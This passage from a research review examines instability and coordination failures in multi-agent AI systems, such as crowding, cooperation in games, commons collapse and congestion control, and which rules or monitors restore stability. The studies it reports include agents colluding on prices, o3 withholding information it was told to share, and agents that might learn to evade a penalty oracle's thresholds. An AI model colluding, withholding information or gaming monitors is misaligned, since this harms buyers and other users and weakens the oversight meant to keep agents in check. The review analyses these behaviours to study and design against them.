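where b is the single agent's success, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at b = 0.17, which the preprint converts to roughly 45%. This looks more exact than it is, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of configurations on the software repair and command-line benchmarks, or 15 of the 16 listed in the preprint. Each configuration used only 20 tasks, so luck could move a score by many points. Such luck favours the rule, because a single agent that happened to do well would land above the threshold, and its team would tend to look worse by comparison even if the two were equally good.

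Even when a single agent scores below the threshold, a team may not help much. On the command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, but the centralized team did much worse and the independent team did barely better.

The claims became more modest as the evidence grew. Kim and Liu's January 2026 Google Research post, also titled *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described 180 configurations and "quantitative scaling principles". The published version covers 80 more configurations and calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Its model picks the best arrangement in 87% of configurations held back for testing, but explains only about 37% of the variation in success.

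### Facts scattered among the members

Agents can also lose information without editing one another's work. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that all members share point to the wrong choice, while facts that only individual members hold point to the right one.

Suppose four people must hire one of two candidates. All four know of three strengths of the first candidate and one strength of the second. Each also knows of one more strength of the second candidate that the others don't. Each person therefore knows of three strengths against two, and if they voted without discussion, all four would choose the first candidate. Together they know of three strengths against five, so the second candidate is the better choice.

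Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, who discussed choices such as hiring, investment or buying property and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time, so the difficulty of the decisions does not explain the groups' failures.

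The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because the task makes the shared evidence misleading, and discussion didn't undo the effect. Their scores don't measure how often groups would fail when the shared facts point to the right answer. Anthropic compares the result with research on people, which found that group members either never mention what only they know or don't insist on it once a consensus has formed. The votes alone can't show which happened here, but counting how many of the decisive facts came up in each discussion would help.

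The computer scientist James Zou told Science News that when one agent in a group has special expertise, the group still tries to reach a compromise, even if every member knows who the expert is. He attributes this to agents being too agreeable.

Some groups have the opposite problem and never agree. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment at NTT Research in which each agent saw a small piece of a hidden flag and the group had to identify the country. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and lower with 64 and 128. In one run, 16 agents found the right answer, while 64 split between two answers. More agents can bring more evidence for a wrong answer as well as the right one. The account comes from NTT Research, the paper is still under review, and the best number of agents depends on the task and the models.

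Telling agents to trust one another more would help some groups and harm others. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. A hidden-profile group needs to listen to a lone member who contradicts the rest, but a liar could easily mislead an agent that always did so.

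## When greater capability makes instability worse

Groups of Mythos 5 agents pooled scattered facts better than groups using older models, yet in Mori and Johnson's bar game the larger models seemed to crowd the resource more. These results are hard to reconcile if capability is a single quantity. An agent that scores higher when tested alone may respond faster and more strongly, reason more like other capable agents, work for longer and reach more systems, or predict others better. Each of these abilities can make a group more or less stable, depending on the group.

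### Choosing the better forecast

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) showed that a market can become unstable because its members choose sensibly between forecasts. Its example is a "cobweb" market, in which producers such as farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. If farmers expect last season's high price to continue, they plant more, and the large harvest pushes the price down.

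Each farmer can use a free, naive forecast, which is last season's price, or pay for an accurate one that allows for what everyone else will plant. More farmers choose the forecast that earned more last season, and the "intensity of choice", β, measures how strongly they favour it.

Suppose that a farmer grows two more units for each extra dollar of expected price, while demand falls by one unit per farmer for each extra dollar of actual price. Let n be the share of farmers who buy the accurate forecast and x the price's distance from equilibrium. Next season's distance is then

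−x · 2(1 − n)/(1 + 2n)

If all the farmers use the naive forecast, each deviation of the price from equilibrium is followed by one twice as large in the opposite direction. Deviations shrink if more than a quarter of the farmers buy the accurate forecast, and the price returns to equilibrium at once if all of them do.

In a calm market, though, farmers have little reason to buy the accurate forecast. With ordinary rising production costs, a farmer who misjudges the price by e dollars loses e² dollars of profit. If the forecast costs $1, it pays for itself only when the price moves by more than $1 between seasons. The share of farmers who buy it is 1/(1 + exp(−βA)), where A is the forecast's profit advantage last season, net of its cost. The table shows what happens after a 10-cent deviation when β = 5.

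| Season | Price's distance from equilibrium | Farmers using the accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.20 | 1% |
| 2 | $0.38 | 1% |
| 3 | −$0.69 | 3% |
| 4 | $0.20 | 67% |
| 5 | −$0.20 | 25% |
| 6 | $0.38 | 1% |
| 7 | −$0.68 | 3% |
| 8 | $0.21 | 64% |

The price swings grow until the accurate forecast is worth its cost. Most farmers then buy it, the price moves back towards equilibrium, and they abandon the forecast again.

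At equilibrium the accurate forecast earns nothing extra, so farmers who buy it are worse off by its cost, C. In this example, more than a quarter of the farmers keep buying it only if β·C is below about 1.1, where β is the intensity of choice. Above that, the market no longer settles, and Brock and Hommes showed that a high enough β leads to chaos. They had already suggested in *Rational Routes to Randomness* (1995) that such instability may be a feature of a fully rational equilibrium.

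Greater capability could raise β by letting agents compare results more exactly, and lower C by making forecasts cheaper. If new agents have half the C but twice the β, β·C stays the same and the market is no more stable near equilibrium. If accurate forecasts were free, half the farmers would use them even in a calm market, and small deviations would die out whatever β was.

### Following the majority

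Responding strongly to other agents is useful when the group's task is to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had groups of language models choose between two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose again.

Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

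½ · (1 + tanh(h·m))

The majority force h, as De Marzo and colleagues call it, is a kind of gain. Suppose 55% of the agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.1. With h = 1, the next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 55%, which on average preserves the lead. The probability is 65% with h = 3, so the lead grows, and 52.5% with h = 0.5, so the lead shrinks.

Unanimity requires a stronger force. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent that chooses again dissents with probability of about exp(−2h), so a group of N agents has about N·exp(−2h) dissenters at a time. There is less than one dissenter if h exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues obtain the same threshold from equations that physicists use for magnets.

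For most models, h fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. h reached the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, h was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. This critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on the knowledge test MMLU. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit for informal human groups at about 200.

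The limit may have more to do with how models read lists than with social behaviour. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) told GPT-4o how many agents held each opinion, and its majority force stopped falling with group size. The same happened when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common. GPT-4o could therefore read a long list, but apparently did not count before choosing its own opinion. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, did not need either change.

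Itkin treats consensus as possible whenever h is above 1, which is a weaker test than unanimity. He reports no size limit for a DeepSeek model whose h stayed near 1.9, but under De Marzo and colleagues' threshold, groups using that model would stop reaching unanimity at about 45 agents.

Neither study rewarded the agents for agreeing or penalised them for crowding. In the hospital, robots that followed the majority this strongly would all end up in one corridor. The experiments don't show whether the models would recognise that situation and respond differently.

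### Similarity, persistence and reach

Reasoning more alike also helps agents when they need to act alike, but hurts them when they need to act differently. Ross and colleagues found that stronger trading models resembled one another more, but did not prove that shared risk rose.

Persistence lets an agent finish a long task and repair its mistakes. It also gives the agent more time to retry a request, restart a dispute with a rival or remember an old grievance. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a game a model could see. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common fund, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 97% of the time with one past round in view and about 70% with 80. In a trust game, its cooperation fell from 54% to 10%. Three other models almost always cooperated in the public goods game, however much history they saw, so a longer memory is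 not harmful in itself.

Reach is the number of other agents or systems an agent can affect. A program that can send email, change shared files and start other programs has more reach than one that only answers questions. Under May's limit for random interactions, if each member of a group affects four times as many others, the maximum strength of influence at which the group remains stable falls by half. This result is theoretical, and it would not apply to agents that used their reach to correct one another's errors.

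### Reasoning models and common funds

Several experiments have tested whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game with four players. Each player either kept 100 points or contributed them to a fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all four. A player who contributes gets 50 points back and gives each of the others 50. Keeping the points is therefore always better for the individual, but if all four contribute, they all double their points.

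In 100 single games, GPT-4o contributed 96 times and o1, a reasoning model, contributed 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, while its "Thinking" version did so twice. These pairs differ in training as well as in how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the reasoning of a single model. GPT-4o's contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps before deciding. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and one sample chain ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the extra steps may have changed its goal as well as its reasoning. Extended thinking had a much smaller effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed 93 times with it and 99 times without.

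In a single game, an agent that cares only about its own points does best to keep them. The repeated game is a better test of capability because even selfish agents can gain from lasting cooperation. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, who contributed less as the game went on. A user choosing between the two for a mixed group would do better with o1, although each o1 agent added lowers the group's earnings.

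A group that steadily contributes little has a bad but stable outcome. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found groups that oscillated. Seven agents played 15 rounds and could each contribute up to 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, they chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to punish another agent by taking away three tokens or to reward it by giving it one.

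Agents running o1-mini reduced their contributions to zero. Agents running o1-preview, or o3-mini at its highest level of reasoning effort, switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Most of the older models without extended reasoning settled into high contributions and used rewards far more than punishments.

The o3-mini results come from a single model at three levels of effort:

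| Reasoning effort | Mean contribution | Mean earnings per round | Earnings without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 |

The last column follows from the rules. Agents that neither contribute nor punish earn 40 tokens a round, and each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for the difference between the last two columns. Punishment cost the average agent about 2 tokens a round at low effort, 5 at medium and more than 10 at high. With more reasoning, the agents contributed more but lost the gains by punishing one another. At high effort, they earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

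The high-effort figures come from a single run, so they could reflect one unlucky group. GPT-4o mini, which isn't a reasoning model, also lost about 7.5 tokens a round to punishment.

### Newer models and free help

Cooperation doesn't consistently rise or fall in newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that a model's developer predicted its level of cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Over successive versions of Google's Flash model, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

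Greater capability might explain why Anthropic's larger models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for its small Haiku models, but different opponents could explain part of the gap. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, while the Haiku models also played against other language models. Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for the larger models.

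Stability also depends on how a model reacts to its partner. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. If two agents with these rates began by cooperating and responded only to each other's last move, each would cooperate 59% of the time in the tenth round and 38% in the long run, because almost every defection would provoke another. If they cooperated after 20% of defections instead, the long-run figure would be 74%. Retaliating consistently protects an agent from exploitation, but it also prolongs accidental conflicts.

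Agents can fail to cooperate even when cooperating carries no penalty. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required information held by other copies. The copies could share information without penalty, and their instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfect group, compared with 50% for o3-mini and 17% for the more capable o3.

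Across eight models, performance had almost no correlation with Chatbot Arena scores (0.16). But with so few models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so they don't show that capability is irrelevant.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the perfect score when software answered every request, but 15% when software sent every request and the agents decided whether to answer. This suggests that o3 understood the task but withheld information. The test is less convincing for o3-mini. In ordinary play it shared enough information to satisfy nearly 95% of requests, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests. The number of automatic requests may have disrupted the agents.

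### Comparisons that vary capability alone

None of these studies changes a model's overall capability while keeping everything else the same. The closest comparisons change one setting of one model, such as Claude's extended thinking, o3-mini's reasoning effort or the length of Llama 4 Scout's history, so each isolates one part of capability. All three changes reduced cooperation or earnings, but by very different amounts, and a longer history did not affect other models. Itkin's test made the task easier for the same model, GPT-4o, so it identifies the ability the model lacked but does not show what a more capable model would do.

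Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence because companies train dispositions as well as skills. This applies to the work of De Marzo, Affonso and Yadav, and to the earlier comparisons on crowding, shared errors, truces and teamwork.

A cleaner experiment would save copies of one model at several stages of training, measure how well each performs alone, and put groups of each into the same games. If later training also changed how selfish the model was, the experimenters would need to measure that separately.

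### Foresight and commitment

One objection is that sufficiently capable agents would foresee instability and prevent it. Early results on GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a polluted river, support this view. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and that the others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of their harvests.

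The rules described in *Theory of Scene* (2026) leave little room for error. A pool holds up to 100 units. After each harvest, whatever is left doubles, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents that take 10 units each per harvest can continue indefinitely. If they take 11 each, the stock left after each harvest is 45, then 35, then 15, and the fourth harvest empties the pool. An agent that could do this calculation would know that 11 is too many.

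Foresight can also speed up the collapse. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that the other four will take 15 units each. If it takes nothing, the fish still run out in the third round and the agent has caught none. Taking 40 units immediately destroys the fishery in the first round, but the agent keeps its catch. Foresight leads the agent to take only 10 units if it can rely on the others to do the same.

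Agents don't always create that assurance when they have the means. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery, discussed possible rules, wrote them as short programs and voted on them. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Extended reasoning and an already stocked treasury each reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

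Some of those laws removed members from the group, and in the hardest version the fishery could not support all five agents by harvesting alone. An agent that votes against its own removal isn't necessarily being short-sighted. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates whether a single planner could have sustained the resource, to separate poor coordination from an impossible task.

Looking ahead can undermine cooperation between two agents as well. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. If both players expect defection in round ten, cooperating in round nine earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

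The objection is stronger when agents want the same outcome and the only danger is that too many of them switch at once. When twelve robots are in one corridor and eight in the other, identical robots can't deduce which two should move. But if each of the twelve moves with a probability of one in six, the split improves about 76% of the time and gets worse less than 4% of the time. The robots need to expect one another to randomise, but they don't need a binding promise.

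Even simple prediction can sometimes prevent a collapse. Fioretti (2020), in *The Less Intelligent the Elements, the More Intelligent the Whole*, simulated predators and their prey. In the basic model, both species survived in only 0.3% of runs. When each species extrapolated trends in the other's behaviour, the two could coexist, but both populations then grew without limit.

The Mythos 5 truces show that some agents can make their own commitments, even if force sometimes came first, but in the fishery votes, a chance to talk and write rules wasn't always enough. Foresight helps most when each agent's best response to the predicted trouble also reduces it, as with the robots. When the best response is to take more before others do, agents also need a reason to trust that others will hold back.

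Agents also can't foresee trouble from facts that never reach them. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) divided 16 clues among agents that had to identify the correct answer from 12 possibilities. A system that used an 8-billion-parameter model and had rules for distributing, checking and combining the clues beat an unstructured system that used a 70-billion-parameter model by 58 percentage points. Both systems made the same number of model calls. The larger model's better reasoning about the clues it received didn't allow it to infer the ones it never saw.

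## Which coordinating structures restore stability, and at what cost

If a lack of coordinating structure causes instability, adding structure should reduce it even when the agents' goals and abilities stay the same. Engineers tested this on the early Internet after heavy traffic had made parts of it almost unusable.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the computers' rules for sending data.

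A sending computer splits data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges them. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and resends it. On busy networks, packets waited so long in queues that senders resent many that were merely delayed. These copies kept the network overloaded, as in Charapko's example of retries. Jacobson estimated that the recommended timer could handle loads only up to 30% of capacity.

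He and his colleague Mike Karels changed the rules in Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. Each sender limits how many packets it has in transit at once. It raises this limit by one packet per round trip while acknowledgements arrive, and halves it when a packet goes missing. Transmission damage destroyed fewer than 1% of packets on most paths, so a missing packet usually meant that a queue had overflowed. A sender that is starting, or restarting after a loss, begins with a single packet and doubles its limit every round trip until it reaches a level it can treat as safe.

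Jacobson tested the change with four computers at the laboratory, each sending a megabyte to a partner at the university over one shared link. With the old rules, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and one of the four transfers got almost none of the link. With the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the link's full capacity after about 20 seconds of shrinking oscillation. The new software also started each transfer slowly, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of halving. But the link and the task were the same in both cases, so the new rules probably caused the improvement.

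### Why adding slowly and halving works

Suppose two senders share a path that carries 100 packets per round trip. One sends 75 and the other 25, a gap of 50. When the path overflows, both halve their rates, to 37.5 and 12.5, and the gap falls to 25. Each then raises its rate by one packet every round trip, so the gap stays at 25 until the path overflows again at 62.5 and 37.5. The next halving cuts the gap to 12.5. The senders approach equal shares without exchanging messages or knowing how many others there are.

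Other rules lack this property. If the senders doubled their rates instead of adding to them, the ratio would stay at three to one, because neither doubling nor halving changes a ratio. If they cut back by subtracting a fixed amount, the gap would stay at 50. Jacobson also warns that growth by multiplication makes traffic "oscillate wildly", because networks are easy to fill and hard to empty.

Total traffic still doesn't settle. In the example it swings between 50 and 100, so on average a quarter of the capacity goes unused unless a queue keeps the path busy during the dips. The rule makes the swings tolerable and the shares fair, which was enough to end the collapse.

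Chiu and Jain (1989) proved in *Analysis of the increase and decrease algorithms for congestion avoidance* that senders using this kind of rule converge to an efficient and fair state from any starting point. Their model assumes that every sender receives the same feedback. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call this assumption unrealistic in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*. If the senders are at 62.5 and 37.5 and only the smaller one loses a packet, the gap widens from 25 to 43.75. But a sender with more packets in the queue is more likely to lose one, so most one-sided losses should narrow the gap.

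The rule also depends on senders following it. Suppose the two senders start at 50 each, but one never halves. At every overflow the honest sender halves, and the two then divide the freed capacity equally. The honest sender's share falls by a quarter each time, from 50 to 37.5, then 28.1, then 21.1. Jacobson concluded that senders alone can prevent overload but can't ensure fair shares. Only the gateways, the machines where traffic streams meet, have enough information to ensure fairness, and they can discard most of the packets from a computer that takes too much.

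Compliance remains voluntary because the IETF, which publishes Internet standards, cannot stop developers from deploying algorithms it hasn't approved. Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* asks developers to test new algorithms for harm to existing traffic. But a draft of the same guidance, the IETF's *New CC Algorithms* (2024), acknowledges that developers widely deployed two well-known algorithms, CUBIC and BBR, without waiting for approval.

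Jacobson's solution is still in use, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. Some later methods respond to an earlier signal. Vegas, published in 1994, treated growing delay as a warning before any packet was lost, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*. An early warning allows a small correction instead of the large cut required after a late one.

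### Changing the rules or changing the model

Congestion control shows that better rules can help, but nobody compared their effect with that of more capable senders. Han compared better rules with more capable agents in simulated groups where something went wrong between the agents having private information and the group making its decision. The table shows the effect of a more capable model or more reasoning alongside the effect of new rules for collecting and checking information.

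| Setting | What goes wrong | Effect of more capability | Effect of new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered clues | The group never brings all the decisive clues together | A 70-billion-parameter model without the rules scored 58 points below an 8-billion one with them | Accuracy rose from 26% to 100% as the rules gathered more clues |
| Faulty records | Invalid reports enter the shared pool | Repeated reasoning over the same pool left accuracy at 0% | Checking each report raised accuracy to 100% |
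| False agreement | Several reports repeat one wrong cue | The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 points below the smaller one with a check | The check put the smaller model ahead |
| Outdated facts | Old entries compete with newer ones | The largest of three models gained most from the rules | Gains of 15, 15 and 30 points, of which only the last was clearly above zero |
| Scattered expertise | Evidence doesn't reach the agent qualified to judge it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well without the rules | DeepSeek V3.2 still gained substantially |
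| Dishonest reports | Some agents report what benefits them | Raising capability from 0.55 to 0.65 on the simulation's scale raised accuracy from 26.5% to about 40% | Auditing 10% of reports raised it to 53.5% |

Han also ran versions that kept a procedure but removed what made it useful. In one, the rules checked only a report's format, not whether it matched the evidence. Accuracy was 50 points higher when the rules checked reports against the evidence. Both versions added a checking step, so the benefit came from keeping a false report out.

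The audits similarly depended on being able to identify a false report and penalize it later. When Han made false reports impossible to identify, none of the four penalty levels improved accuracy. The dishonest agents in this setting were simple simulated ones. When Han gave their role to Llama and Mistral language models, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the audits had no dishonesty to deter.

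Han designed each setting around a failure that the rules could fix, which makes the largest gains less surprising. In the clue game, three agents with two cards each can see at most 6 of the 16 cards between them, while four agents with four cards each can see all 16. Stronger models could do without some of the rules when they already had the necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules in the three settings where Han tested it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed them less than DeepSeek did.

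Rules can also make decisions worse. Han tested models on questions that required evidence from several documents, giving them the same passages either as an ordered list or as a structured public record. Accuracy was 6.7 points lower with the record.

These results support the claim about missing structure for groups that fail to share or check information. None of the settings contains an oscillation or an overloaded resource, so the case for other remedies needs other evidence.

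### Randomness, damping and spare capacity

Random access reduces the correlation between agents' requests. The coin-flip baselines did this, but each agent had to know the capacity ratio. Exponential backoff, one of the rules Jacobson added, works without that knowledge. A sender roughly doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt.

Suppose eight agents have collided and each picks one of several time slots at random for its next attempt. With two slots, almost no agent gets a slot to itself. On average, about one does with four slots, three with eight, and five with sixteen. Repeatedly doubling the number of slots, known as exponential backoff, therefore spreads the agents out until most succeed, however many there are. The drawback is delay, since some agents wait through many empty slots. Jacobson also cites a proof that exponential backoff can fail with an unlimited number of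 users, but considers it good enough in practice. For AI agents, the best evidence remains Agyemang and colleagues' test of spaced retries.

Damping lowers the gain, but it also slows the response to real changes. Jacobson's senders estimate the usual round-trip time by moving their estimate a fraction g of the way towards each new measurement. With a small g, they largely ignore random variation but take about 1/g measurements to notice a real change. He advises that a g that is too small is almost always better than one that is too large. Slow growth causes a similar delay. If two senders have 50 packets each and one finishes, the other needs 50 round trips to take up the free capacity. The mathematics of delayed feedback strongly supports damping, though the adaptive cruise controls show that a stronger reaction to the right signal can also stabilise a group.

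Spare capacity lets a group recover from an overload that has already happened. Jacobson describes a path that holds 16 packets and a sender that keeps 22 in transit. The extra six form a queue, which never shrinks because the sender adds a new packet each time one leaves. The queue clears only if, for a while, packets leave faster than they arrive. Servers that fail from overload also need spare capacity to recover. Adding capacity requires no cooperation from the agents, but somebody has to pay for it even though it usually stands idle, and agents that retry without limit can fill any amount of it.

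### Varied models, circuit breakers and arbiters

Varying the agents' models should also reduce correlation, but the evidence is weaker. Although variety stabilized the simulated groups that reacted to old information, Chen found that language models from different families still shared many errors. Variety can even be harmful in a threshold cascade.

A circuit breaker halts activity when some measure passes a limit. In the flash crash of 2010, the exchange's pause in all E-mini trading apparently worked, while the separate pauses by firms trading individual shares made matters worse. This suggests that a breaker should stop the whole interaction rather than single agents, but we can't tell from one afternoon what would have happened without the pause. A breaker also interrupts useful work, and it doesn't remove the cause, so if the hospital robots stop for a minute and then read the same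 map, they will turn into the same corridor.

An arbiter settles what agents can't settle among themselves. The festival mediator and Cursor's planners seemed to help, but neither test was well controlled, and Anthropic did not run its group search for software flaws without the arbiter for comparison. An arbiter also needs real authority, since Anthropic's prompts that only named a chief executive made little difference.

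Reputation could discourage bad conduct without a central judge if agents that cheat lose future partners. Anthropic says that agents lack this protection today, with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", but it did not test what would happen if they had it. Reputation works only if it follows an agent, but an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will. Han's audits add another requirement, that others can tell when an agent has cheated. A long memory can also prolong disputes, as it seemed to do for Llama 4 Scout.

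### Penalties set out in advance

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance graph, a public structure that combines monitoring, penalties and a way back to good standing. The graph lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. A public rulebook, the manifest, defines what triggers each move. A program called the oracle looks for violations in public records, and another called the controller applies the penalties, without anyone needing to inspect or retrain the agents.

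Penalties should make violations unprofitable. If p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty and S is the resulting loss, then p·S must be at least as large as the gain from the violation. For example, if an agent would gain $100 by colluding and has a 25% chance of being penalized, the penalty must cost it at least $400.

A graph with only two standings, active and suspended, needs about three settings, but a small pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as a cartel. A graph with warnings, fines and several ways back to active standing needs at least 18 settings, which are harder for designers to get right and for agents to understand.

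Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach scales well. Checking every pair among 100 agents would take 4,950 comparisons, whereas designers need to verify the graph only once. But the gain that a penalty must outweigh may change when new agents arrive or existing ones find a new strategy. The graph would then need another check.

In a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. They could not talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions:

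| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Governance graph with penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The models were the same in all three conditions, and the graph reduced average collusion in all six model combinations. The written ban had little effect overall and was followed by more collusion when both firms used GPT-5 Mini. Firms using different models colluded about as much as firms using the same one, which is further evidence against relying on varied models.

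The controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and at least one firm faced enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs. Suspension, the closest equivalent to a circuit breaker in this experiment, happened only 12 times, so the results provide little evidence of its effect.

The measure of success is weak because the researchers scored collusion using the same two features the oracle looked for, concentrated markets and specialised firms. Firms could have learned to avoid these features, and so avoid fines, while keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16%, but this figure reflects fines as well as lower earnings from collusion, so it doesn't show how much buyers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms is a narrow test.

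The experiment shows that enforced rules can change the behaviour of agents that ignore a written ban. But collusion is also a stable outcome, so the result doesn't show that a governance graph would damp an oscillation or stop a cascade. Pierucci and colleagues plan tests on the spread of false news and on credit markets, where cascades matter more.

### The costs of a coordinator

A central coordinator can restore stability when separate agents can't, because it sees their combined demand. But the whole group stops when the coordinator fails. If it works 99.9% of the time, the group still stops for almost nine hours a year, however reliable the agents are. If it makes decisions one at a time and each takes two seconds, the group gets at most 30 decisions a minute, whether it has ten agents or a thousand. A wrong decision also reaches every agent at once, as an error in a shared forecast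 does.

Backup coordinators reduce the risk of depending on a single coordinator, but they must be coordinated with each other, as the clash between Amazon's address-updating processes showed. Agents can instead follow local rules, such as those for customers and providers in Internet routing. These rules avoid a central point of failure but restrict what each agent may choose.

### A channel for collusion

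Agents that can communicate to solve a shared problem can also use that communication to exploit others. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where sellers with identical wholesale costs set their own prices, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war would only hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

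Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with identical costs should also charge identical prices if they compete fully. Anthropic doesn't report the price level, which would settle the question.

However, public prices can sustain collusion without any conversation. Suppose three sellers each charge $15 for an item that costs them $10 and share 30 buyers equally, so each earns $50 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $14.99 wins all 30 buyers and earns almost $150. But if the others match the cut before buyers respond, that seller earns slightly less than $50. Sellers therefore have less reason to compete when they can see one another's prices sooner.

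Closing private channels is therefore not enough, and closing public ones would remove information that buyers need. The forum that Anthropic suggests for agents that flood a job queue carries the same risk. An operator could let agents post only their expected demand, but would still have to watch the outcomes, because the firms in the governance experiment divided their market without exchanging messages, using only past quantities, prices and profits.

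### Who can impose the rules

The choice of remedy also depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Any single organisation has fewer controls available in the second situation than in the first, and fewest in the third.

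A company that owns a job queue can reject excess requests without asking anyone. Companies that share a market need to agree on the oracle, the penalties and who may change them. On the open Internet, an organisation can make its own agents wait after a failed request but not anyone else's, so its agents may lose their share by waiting.
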